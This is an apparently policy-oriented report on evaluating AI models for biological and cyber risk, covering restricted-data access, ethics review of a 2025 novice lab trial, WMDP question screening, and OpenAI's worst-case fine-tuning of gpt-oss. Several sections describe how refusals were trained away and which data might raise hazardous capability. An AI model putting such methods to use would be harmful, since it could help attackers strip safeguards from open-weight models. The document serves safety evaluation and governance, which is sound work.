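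Other countries would also need to adopt the restrictions, because a researcher can post data anywhere. Another option is to control the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a framework published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in January 2026, which sets access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk. Controlling access to the tools would work best for those that stay on the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, restricting new data may be the only one of the two options that still has any effect.

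### Whether evaluators would get access

The proposal promises regulated access for "legitimate researchers", and co-author Jassi Pannu told Axios the same. It does not mention AI evaluators. It lists public health and pandemic preparation as the purposes of access, and users would have to agree not to pursue malicious or unduly dangerous aims. An evaluator who wants to make a model as dangerous as possible in order to measure the danger could fail that condition if a reviewer read the application literally.

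Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless have good reason to give evaluators access to the data. They ask for systematic studies of how including or excluding a dataset changes a model's abilities, so that the Board can assign data to the right level. Those studies are fine-tuning evaluations, and nobody could run them on new data at the upper levels without access to it. The Board's rules should therefore name safety evaluation as a legitimate purpose.

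The secure environments would suit this work in one respect, because an evaluator needs to take out only test scores. Approved users bring their code to the data, and only results that pass a check may leave. For the most hazardous data, the trained weights would have to stay inside too. An evaluator could still fine-tune one copy of the model on proxy data and another on restricted data, then leave with the two scores. The difference between them would measure *r* − *p*, the advantage of real data over proxy data.

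A developer of a closed model would have to trust the environment with the model's weights, which are commercially valuable. The environment would also need enough computing power to train a large model, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect this could require special equipment or a partnership with a big cloud company. Existing secure environments mostly hold health records and do not support training on that scale.

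Delay might be the bigger obstacle, as it can be with export licences. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. The proposal includes guaranteed response times and a right of appeal, but does not specify how long a response could take. Advance approval for a standing team of evaluators would help more than a quick decision on each test.

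*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* suggests a different control, a risk-benefit review before anyone trains a biological model on sensitive data or trains one likely to have a worrying capability. The review is meant to assess the risks of new models before they are built. If the requirement applied to fine-tuning, it would unintentionally cover an evaluator's temporary copy of a model, which nobody intends to release. Unless the rule distinguished such copies from new models, a developer might need one review to build a model and another to test how dangerous it is.

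## Ethics review and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices

Testing whether a chatbot helps beginners do laboratory work requires putting beginners in a laboratory, and two kinds of committee may have to approve the plan. A research ethics board protects the participants, and a biosafety committee checks that the biological work is safe. Neither is responsible for deciding whether a dataset or a published result could help an attacker, so some researchers have arranged that check themselves.

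### What an ethics board decides

US regulations call an ethics board an institutional review board. Its duties come mainly from the Common Rule, which the health department and 15 other federal agencies adopted in 1991. According to a 2022 Federal Register notice, the rule's basic requirements include board review, documented consent from participants and a written assurance from the institution.

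The 1991 text, which the National Academies reproduce, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through interaction with that person or identifiable private information. This definition covers a novice in a laboratory trial but not a language model. It ordinarily does not cover an expert who writes test questions either, because the questions are about biology, not the expert.

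The board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Under the rule, as published in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example, but its wording also seems to cover the help that a published result might give a terrorist. A board could therefore reject a trial because a participant might catch an infection, but probably not because the paper might teach somebody to spread one. This limit stops boards from blocking research merely because they dislike where it could lead. Board members can still raise concerns about misuse, and researchers can choose to act on them.

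### What a biosafety committee decides

An institutional biosafety committee reviews experiments with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made artificially. It applies the NIH Guidelines, which cover the containment and safe conduct of this work. A few kinds of experiment also need approval from NIH itself, such as giving a microorganism a drug-resistance trait that it is not known to acquire naturally (Middle Tennessee State University, 2026).

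The committee considers people outside the building only because an organism might reach them. In a 2018 proposal, NIH described the focus of the Guidelines as biosafety oversight. Like the Select Agent Program, the committee has no authority over text files.

### When the law requires review

According to Health Information & the Law, the Common Rule applies to research conducted or supported by a federal agency that has adopted the rule. It can also apply to privately funded research that the government regulates, such as trials of experimental drugs. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) describes the NIH Guidelines as mandatory for every institution that receives NIH funding for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules. Researchers at these institutions must comply even if NIH does not fund their own project. Each institution must also set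 up a standing committee, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*.

| Evaluation | Do federal rules require an ethics board? | Do they require a biosafety committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model and scoring its answers | No | No |
| Comparing how well people plan an experiment on paper, with and without a model | Yes, if a federal agency runs or funds it | No |
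| Having novices do genetic work in a laboratory | Yes, if a federal agency runs or funds it | Yes, if the institution has NIH funding for such work |
| Publishing a set of test questions | No | No |

Ethics reviews also happen where no federal rule requires them. Many universities send all research on people to an ethics board, whoever funds it. A private funder can make review a condition of its grant, and researchers can ask for one because they think it is right or because a journal will expect it. An evaluator who finds a review too slow needs to know where the requirement comes from, because a university can change its policy and a funder can waive its condition, but neither can waive a federal regulation.

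The law probably did apply to a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which non-experts used OpenAI's models to learn how to engineer bacteria that produce insulin. The laboratory paid for the study through its own research programme, which is federal, and states that the study had ethics approval.

### The trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of this kind took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

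Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and then pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Five tasks together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, all with harmless materials. The last was to measure a quantity of RNA.

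Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Each ratio in the table is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
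| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these comparisons shows a clear effect. The cell-growing task came closest to showing one, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant, though the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes.

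The AI group's success rate was 5.2%, against 6.6% in the comparison group, but nine successes in total are too few to show that the models did not help. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the comparison group's. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

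Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also reduce the chance of success. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The analysis was not planned in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned comparison. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but those results come from the same participants, so they are not independent support.

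The ratio of 1.4 is for a single task. For the core sequence, the same model gives only 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), whereas three independent tasks with the single-task ratio would give nearly 2.9. The gains need not multiply, because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others.

### Who approved the trial

Advarra, a company that provides ethics boards for other organisations, approved the protocol and its later amendments. The trial also had a biosafety committee. Its grants came from three private bodies: the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Neither the Common Rule nor the NIH Guidelines would normally require review of privately funded work at a private laboratory. But Cambridge has had its own ordinance on recombinant DNA since the 1970s, so local law may have required the biosafety committee.

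An advisory board of ten people with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks to people outside the trial, which the ethics board's remit excludes. The advisory board advised on the trial's design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. No federal rule appears to have required such a board.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial, each had a representative on the ten-member board that decided whether to publish the result. The Forum is an industry association, and the result concerned its members' products. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial, but they do not say the same about publication. The paper was published, and nothing suggests that the Forum's seat influenced it, but a board with no funders on it would be easier to trust.

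### Why the tasks were harmless

Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, used a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria and produced a virus that does not cause disease. Hong and colleagues present these choices as risk mitigation. They also kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody carried out one virus project from beginning to end. If the trial had used a select agent, all 153 novices would have needed government approval to handle it.

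These precautions made the trial less realistic. Participants never had to join the steps together, which may be where a novice most needs help. The researchers also simplified the DNA task and supplied the laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and AI could be either more or less useful for that than for measuring liquids. The completion rates therefore do not show how many novices could make a dangerous virus, with or without AI.

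The trial gives evidence that a model's high score on expert written questions can overstate how much it helps a novice. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group could use o3, yet participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, which beginners would struggle to notice.

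The trial may still understate how much the model helps more skilled people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more for catastrophic risk than help to novices and will come first. The post is right that the trial cannot address this, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of experience.

Nobody fine-tuned the models either, so the trial is evidence about *B*, the capability before extra training, and doesn't measure *p* or *r*. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The models also date from mid-2025, and the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Developers have released several generations since, so the upper figure of 2.62 is not an upper limit for current models.

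### How the makers of WMDP screened their questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers use it to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to test ways of removing that knowledge. OpenAI later used it as training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, but later counts give 3,668.

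The set had no human subjects and involved no organisms, so neither kind of committee had a reason to review it. Its makers limited the danger partly through their choice of subjects. They wrote about knowledge close to the hazardous kind, such as something an attacker would have to learn first or one component of a larger weapon. Then they screened the results:

1. Specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately.
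2. Two further specialists checked every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were about those subjects.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication complied with US export controls, including ITAR and the EAR.

Only the export check addressed a legal duty. The team took the first two steps voluntarily, and those steps could remove a question even if it was legal to publish.

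### The case for screening, and its cost

A question and its answer together state a fact, and a large set of them shows which facts specialists think are important. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the WMDP benchmark might "inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". A team that wrongly withholds a harmless question can release it later, but no one can undo publication. Judge Warren reasoned similarly in the Progressive case, though here caution only makes the test less informative.

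Screening still limits what an evaluator can learn, because it removes the most informative questions. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. A high score on the removed questions would be more worrying.

The team was able to check how much it had lost. It had taken 122 sensitive questions out of the biology part, about 7% of the total, and kept them as a private set. Two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. The team then applied unlearning, which alters a model to remove its knowledge of a subject. Yi-34B's score on the public biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% that guessing would give, and its private score fell to a similar level. (Unlearning would not protect an open-weight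 model. When the team fine-tuned another model on computer-security text, its lost score on that subject came back.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones. They deserve credit for testing this, but the test was small. With 122 questions, a score near 76% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Both sets of questions came from the same project and had the same format, and many of the public ones were based on open papers that the models had probably seen in training. Some questions may also be sensitive because of what they reveal to a reader rather than because they are hard for a model. Equal scores on those would not be surprising and do not show that the public set can stand in for the private one when the model is much stronger.

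Keeping questions private helps measurement because developers cannot train on them by accident. But the export exemption for published information does not cover private questions. If any of the 122 questions contain controlled technology, the team might need a licence to show them to some foreign evaluators.

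## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss without restricted data

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, then checked whether they crossed its own danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiment, list no classified material or new pathogen experiments among the training data. Their paper is probably the fullest public account of how dangerous a developer can make a model with public text, company data and a large budget.

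### The attacker OpenAI imitated

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data on the harmful subject and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training rewards its better attempts. The test therefore gives the attacker better methods than most real attackers have, but its assumptions about data may be less generous.

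OpenAI first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. The copy then refused almost no unsafe requests and could still answer difficult science questions as well as before. For the biology version, OpenAI mixed this training with biology tasks that the model worked through using a web browser, because browsing had substantially raised biology scores in its earlier tests.

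### The biology training data

OpenAI had already limited what gpt-oss knew about weapons. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words, it filtered out harmful text, especially hazardous biology, and cut several other biology datasets by about half. The biology version then trained on five kinds of data:

- Public question sets. These were the biology questions from GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, the DNA-cloning problems from LAB-Bench, and BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols.
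- OpenAI's internal sets. One covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out, and OpenAI made it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Others covered biology translation and organic chemistry.
- Protocols with planted errors. OpenAI's closed model o3 put mistakes into laboratory protocols from the internet, and gpt-oss learned to find them.
- Browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool.
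- The data that had taught the model not to refuse.

Assembling some of these sets took more expertise than a novice would have. But the WMDP questions OpenAI trained on were those that specialists had judged safe to publish after removing the most sensitive ones.

### Strong on written questions, weak on failed experiments

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The expert scores in the table come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

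| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: explaining errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: explaining errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

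A "strong expert" here means an expert at the 80th percentile. The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so a developer who tested only that version would have learned nothing about its knowledge.

The fine-tuned model scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its danger threshold, on every test except possibly the tacit-knowledge questions. Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead on those questions, while OpenAI ranks o3 first in the model card. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a third figure, with gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The Wallace paper and the model card used slightly different versions of the model, and a one-point gap is too small to matter on a test like this.

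The fine-tuned model generally scored highest among the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came close. OpenAI did not fine-tune those three models, so an attacker could probably get more from them than their scores indicate. Both points support OpenAI's argument that releasing gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had, but they are not evidence that the model was harmless.

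SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the fine-tuned model on four of its own question sets. On average, the model matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by about three to five points. SecureBio also gave it longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. Overall, SecureBio judged the model shallower and less reliable than o3.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

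The hacking version improved much less. OpenAI trained it on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions, and its score on the hardest challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The training set contained no real vulnerabilities still unknown to software makers, so it also lacked hazardous data.

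### Where the improvement came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, and less of it to the biology data. One explanation is that gpt-oss had already learned most of what it could from such data, in which case real hazardous data might not add much either. Another is that question sets and invented errors are poor training data, and that gpt-oss would have learned more from laboratory records. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI did not try better data for comparison.

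OpenAI therefore measured *B* + *p*, the model's capability after training on proxy data, and judged it to be below the threshold *T*. To extend that result to an attacker with real hazardous data, a reader would need to know how far below *T* it was. OpenAI has not published *T*, but there are signs that the margin was thin. o3 was close to the High threshold, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's question sets. OpenAI was also already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model released in July 2025, as High in biology. If the margin was thin, real data would not have needed to be much better than proxy data to bring the model up to the threshold.

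The model's weak scores on troubleshooting failed experiments support OpenAI's case. Some kinds of hazardous data might not correct this weakness. A stolen recipe, for example, would not necessarily help a model work out why a cell culture had died. Laboratory records of what went wrong in past experiments are the kind of data most likely to help.

### What METR could ask for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. They read an early draft and details of the training data, saw results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

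METR made 17 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The most important recommendation was to fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three, so a model that also beat them on ProtocolQA would have been hard to describe as below High. OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with planted errors, and the model still scored below the experts.

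METR counts that request as met, but the data had an obvious weakness because o3 wrote the errors, and o3 was worse than the experts at explaining errors in protocols. Training on this data covers the mistakes o3 can generate but misses others that happen in real laboratories.

For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, and described what happens when a step goes wrong. They submitted more than 100, and OpenAI kept 52. It needed these for testing, but with more time it could have commissioned a much larger set, which would have been better training data than what it used.

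METR says that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with obtainable data. Proposing a government dataset or a new experiment would therefore have been no use, even if a reviewer thought it would change the result. The review supports OpenAI's use of the data it had, but does not address whether restricted data would have made the model more dangerous. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than the imagined one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

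METR also asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning it set them before the tests, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an unpublished draft from this part of its account, and says its conclusions did not change.

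### Law, cost and choice

Wallace and colleagues give no legal reason for their choice of data. They say that collecting such data takes careful work by experts, and that their own dataset was fairly small and only partly covered the necessary skills. The table lists what OpenAI might have added. Its last column is partly inference, since OpenAI has not explained most of these omissions.

| Possible extra data | Would US law have stopped OpenAI? | Likeliest obstacle |
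|---|---|---|
| Text that its own filters had removed from pretraining | Probably not, if the text was public | OpenAI did not attempt it |
| More expert-written protocols and failed experiments | No, though some foreign staff might need export licences to see data on listed pathogens | Time and cost |
| Another organisation's private pathogen data | No, if the owner agreed, with the same export limits | The owner's consent |
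| New experiments on select agents | Only outside a registered laboratory with approved staff | Time and cost, then law |
| Classified government data | Yes, unless the government took part | Law |

Only the last row is a clear legal prohibition, and it may not have affected this experiment much. OpenAI was imitating a skilled private attacker, who would not normally have classified files either. OpenAI also did not fine-tune for nuclear weapons, the subject where secrecy law is strictest.

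The most striking omission is the filtered text in the first row. OpenAI had selected it as hazardous and presumably still had it or could collect it again. A determined attacker could find much of it online. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back might have raised the model's capabilities further, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning. The model could make up for some of the loss by looking things up with its browser, but reading a page during a test is different from having learned a subject. OpenAI could have roughly measured *r* − *p*, the advantage of hazardous public data over proxy data, by training one copy with the filtered text and one without it.

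Export controls may still have influenced the work, since OpenAI later complained about them, but neither the paper nor the model card connects them to gpt-oss.

### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues cautiously infer that an attacker might get little quick benefit from giving gpt-oss more biology text. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scores about the same on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data they had used for gpt-oss, and the two models had similar scores on biology tests.

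The comparison is reasonable evidence about the effect of adding more of the same public text. Public biology texts overlap heavily, so if 40 documents explain a technique, a model trained on 20 of them will probably still learn it. But neither model was trained on methods recorded only in one laboratory's notebooks, so the comparison doesn't show what those notebooks would add.

The result also provides little evidence about the effect of the text that the filters removed. Halving a dataset reduces the amount of text on a subject, whereas a filter aimed at hazardous knowledge may remove nearly everything on a narrow topic. Wallace and colleagues call the result a finding about filtering, but the difference they describe between the two models is the halving. They do not report whether o4-mini's training text had passed through the same weapons filters. If it had, both models lacked the same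 documents, and similar scores would be unsurprising.

The two models differ in more than their biology data, and comparing a single pair cannot show which differences cancelled out. Most of the tests are harmless proxies, and hazardous knowledge might not improve scores on them. Some protein and DNA models improved once researchers gave them the missing viral data. Those results may not apply to chatbots, but they are a reason not to assume that missing data is unimportant.

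### The danger of the fine-tuned weights

An evaluator can have a good reason to avoid hazardous data even when the law allows its use. Fine-tuning for a worst-case test produces a model that refuses nothing and is as capable in the dangerous subject as the evaluator can make it. Anyone who steals the weights gets that model without having to train it. Wallace and colleagues withheld their weights and described their method only in outline.

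Theft would take little equipment. The weights of gpt-oss-120b occupy about 61 gigabytes, according to OpenAI, so they fit on a cheap memory stick. The model runs on a single high-end graphics processor.

How much a thief would gain from stealing a fine-tuned copy of the model depends on its training data. The copy OpenAI trained on public and company data would save a thief perhaps a million dollars and some months of work. A copy trained on unpublished pathogen research could give the thief knowledge they could not get any other way, in a more usable form than the original files. Refusing to train on such data is therefore a safety decision, though it also limits what the test can show.

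The risk of theft is weakest as an objection to using the data that evaluators most need, which is data attackers can already find. Training a model on it adds little to the harm if the model is stolen, and leaving it out makes the test less realistic. Theft would be very harmful if the model had been trained on documents that only a government holds, but the usual attacker could not have trained on them, so the test loses little realism without them. On this reasoning, OpenAI could have used the text it had filtered out of its training data, with good security, and was right to avoid anything much more closely held.

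Private laboratory data is the hard case because a skilled group might generate similar data or steal it. An evaluator could train a model on such data using computers disconnected from the internet, record the scores and delete the weights. This would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and outsiders would have to trust that the weights had been deleted.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Tse and colleagues call tests under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open-weight release. No other developer appears to have published a comparable experiment on its own language model in 2026. Other developers that have explained their open-weight releases in detail rely mainly on other evidence.

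In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta describes private tests of tasks that "directly map to harmful biological agents, or to intentional proxies of those agents". It concludes that releasing the model openly is unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. These tests may be closer to real weapons work than OpenAI's, but a realistic test does not show what an attacker could add by training the model.

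Academic researchers have continued to fine-tune biological models, mostly with public data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who trains an open model on public biological datasets to design viruses. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, published by Princeton CITP and written by members of the same project, reports that harmful knowledge can remain in a model after its developers filter the training data, and that common techniques can recover it.

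Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger open-weight model than gpt-oss and uses newer versions of SecureBio's tests. Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. A score of 31% is better than the median expert's. Beam also refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, second among the 13. The biology evaluation does not describe any version of Beam that Reflection AI had fine-tuned to imitate an attacker. Anyone who downloads Beam can try to train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the 61% score is a better guide than the refusal rate to the capability an attacker would have.

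Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1. The specialists who wrote the marking scheme left out several key steps to avoid helping an attacker, so the scores don't reflect whether a plan got those steps right.

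The company concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The low scores are consistent with that, but every participant had a model, so the trial cannot show how much better or worse people would have done without one. It also does not measure how much a fine-tuned Beam would help someone with training.

Reflection AI bases its case for release on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what comparable open models already pose. OpenAI used the same comparison for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together push open models past the danger threshold, without any developer finding that its own model made much difference. Guarding against this requires estimating absolute risk, which for an open-weight model must include what attackers could add with their own data.

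## Government AI institutes and evaluators with security clearances

A developer that fine-tunes its own model can use only data it may lawfully hold. Government evaluators can in principle also use classified data, because some have security clearances and other agencies already hold the files. The United States and Britain each have an institute that tests AI models for national security risks before release. In June 2026 President Trump also gave a large role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service that specialises in communications and computer security. These bodies have published very little about chemical or biological tests, so outsiders mostly have to decide how far to trust results they cannot inspect.

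### Two institutes that cannot stop a release

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under a Biden order that Trump later revoked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it new tasks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The Commerce Department expected it to work closely with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies.

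In autumn 2026, when Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The older name is still more familiar.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.

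The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, but NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place in one or how many CAISI staff hold clearances. Since CAISI's task is to lead unclassified work, cleared experts from other agencies would probably do much of any classified testing. A classified environment also does not necessarily allow Restricted Data, as with the nuclear agency's tests of Claude.

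CAISI is small and has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs CAISI, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts it at $15 million and calls for Congress to authorise at least $100 million.

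The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These links make it likely that AISI can draw on secret knowledge about hacking, but they are weaker evidence of access to secrets about pathogens or nerve agents.

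Neither institute has the power to demand access to a model or block its release. According to Transformer, nobody at the companies or in the US government is legally required to listen to CAISI. AISI also lacks regulatory powers, so it could not require access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

### What the June 2026 order provides

Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models on 2 June. Its text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The other was a voluntary arrangement with developers, which works like this:

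1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

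The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence for new models. It also concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities". HSF Kramer describes the review as covering other national security concerns, but the section on testing mentions no biological, chemical or nuclear capability. A developer that wanted cleared experts to test a model's biological capabilities would still have to arrange this through CAISI or directly with another agency.

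It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objects that a developer cannot refuse the label even if it withholds its model, and that the label rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". HSF Kramer sees stronger pressure in the export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic's models ten days after the order, even though Anthropic had given officials a preview. Other companies might now volunteer for testing because they fear similar controls.

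The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the document in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for key papers under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in November officials refused to hand the papers over (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

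The White House told developers in August that the classified programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), possibly because selecting trusted partners makes little sense for a model that anyone can download. But attackers can fine-tune open-weight models on hazardous data more freely than any others. The programme therefore leaves out both the kind of model and the subjects for which secret training data would be most informative.

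The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would widen the testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would check whether the models could help with hacking or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30 more, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Congress has not passed the bill.

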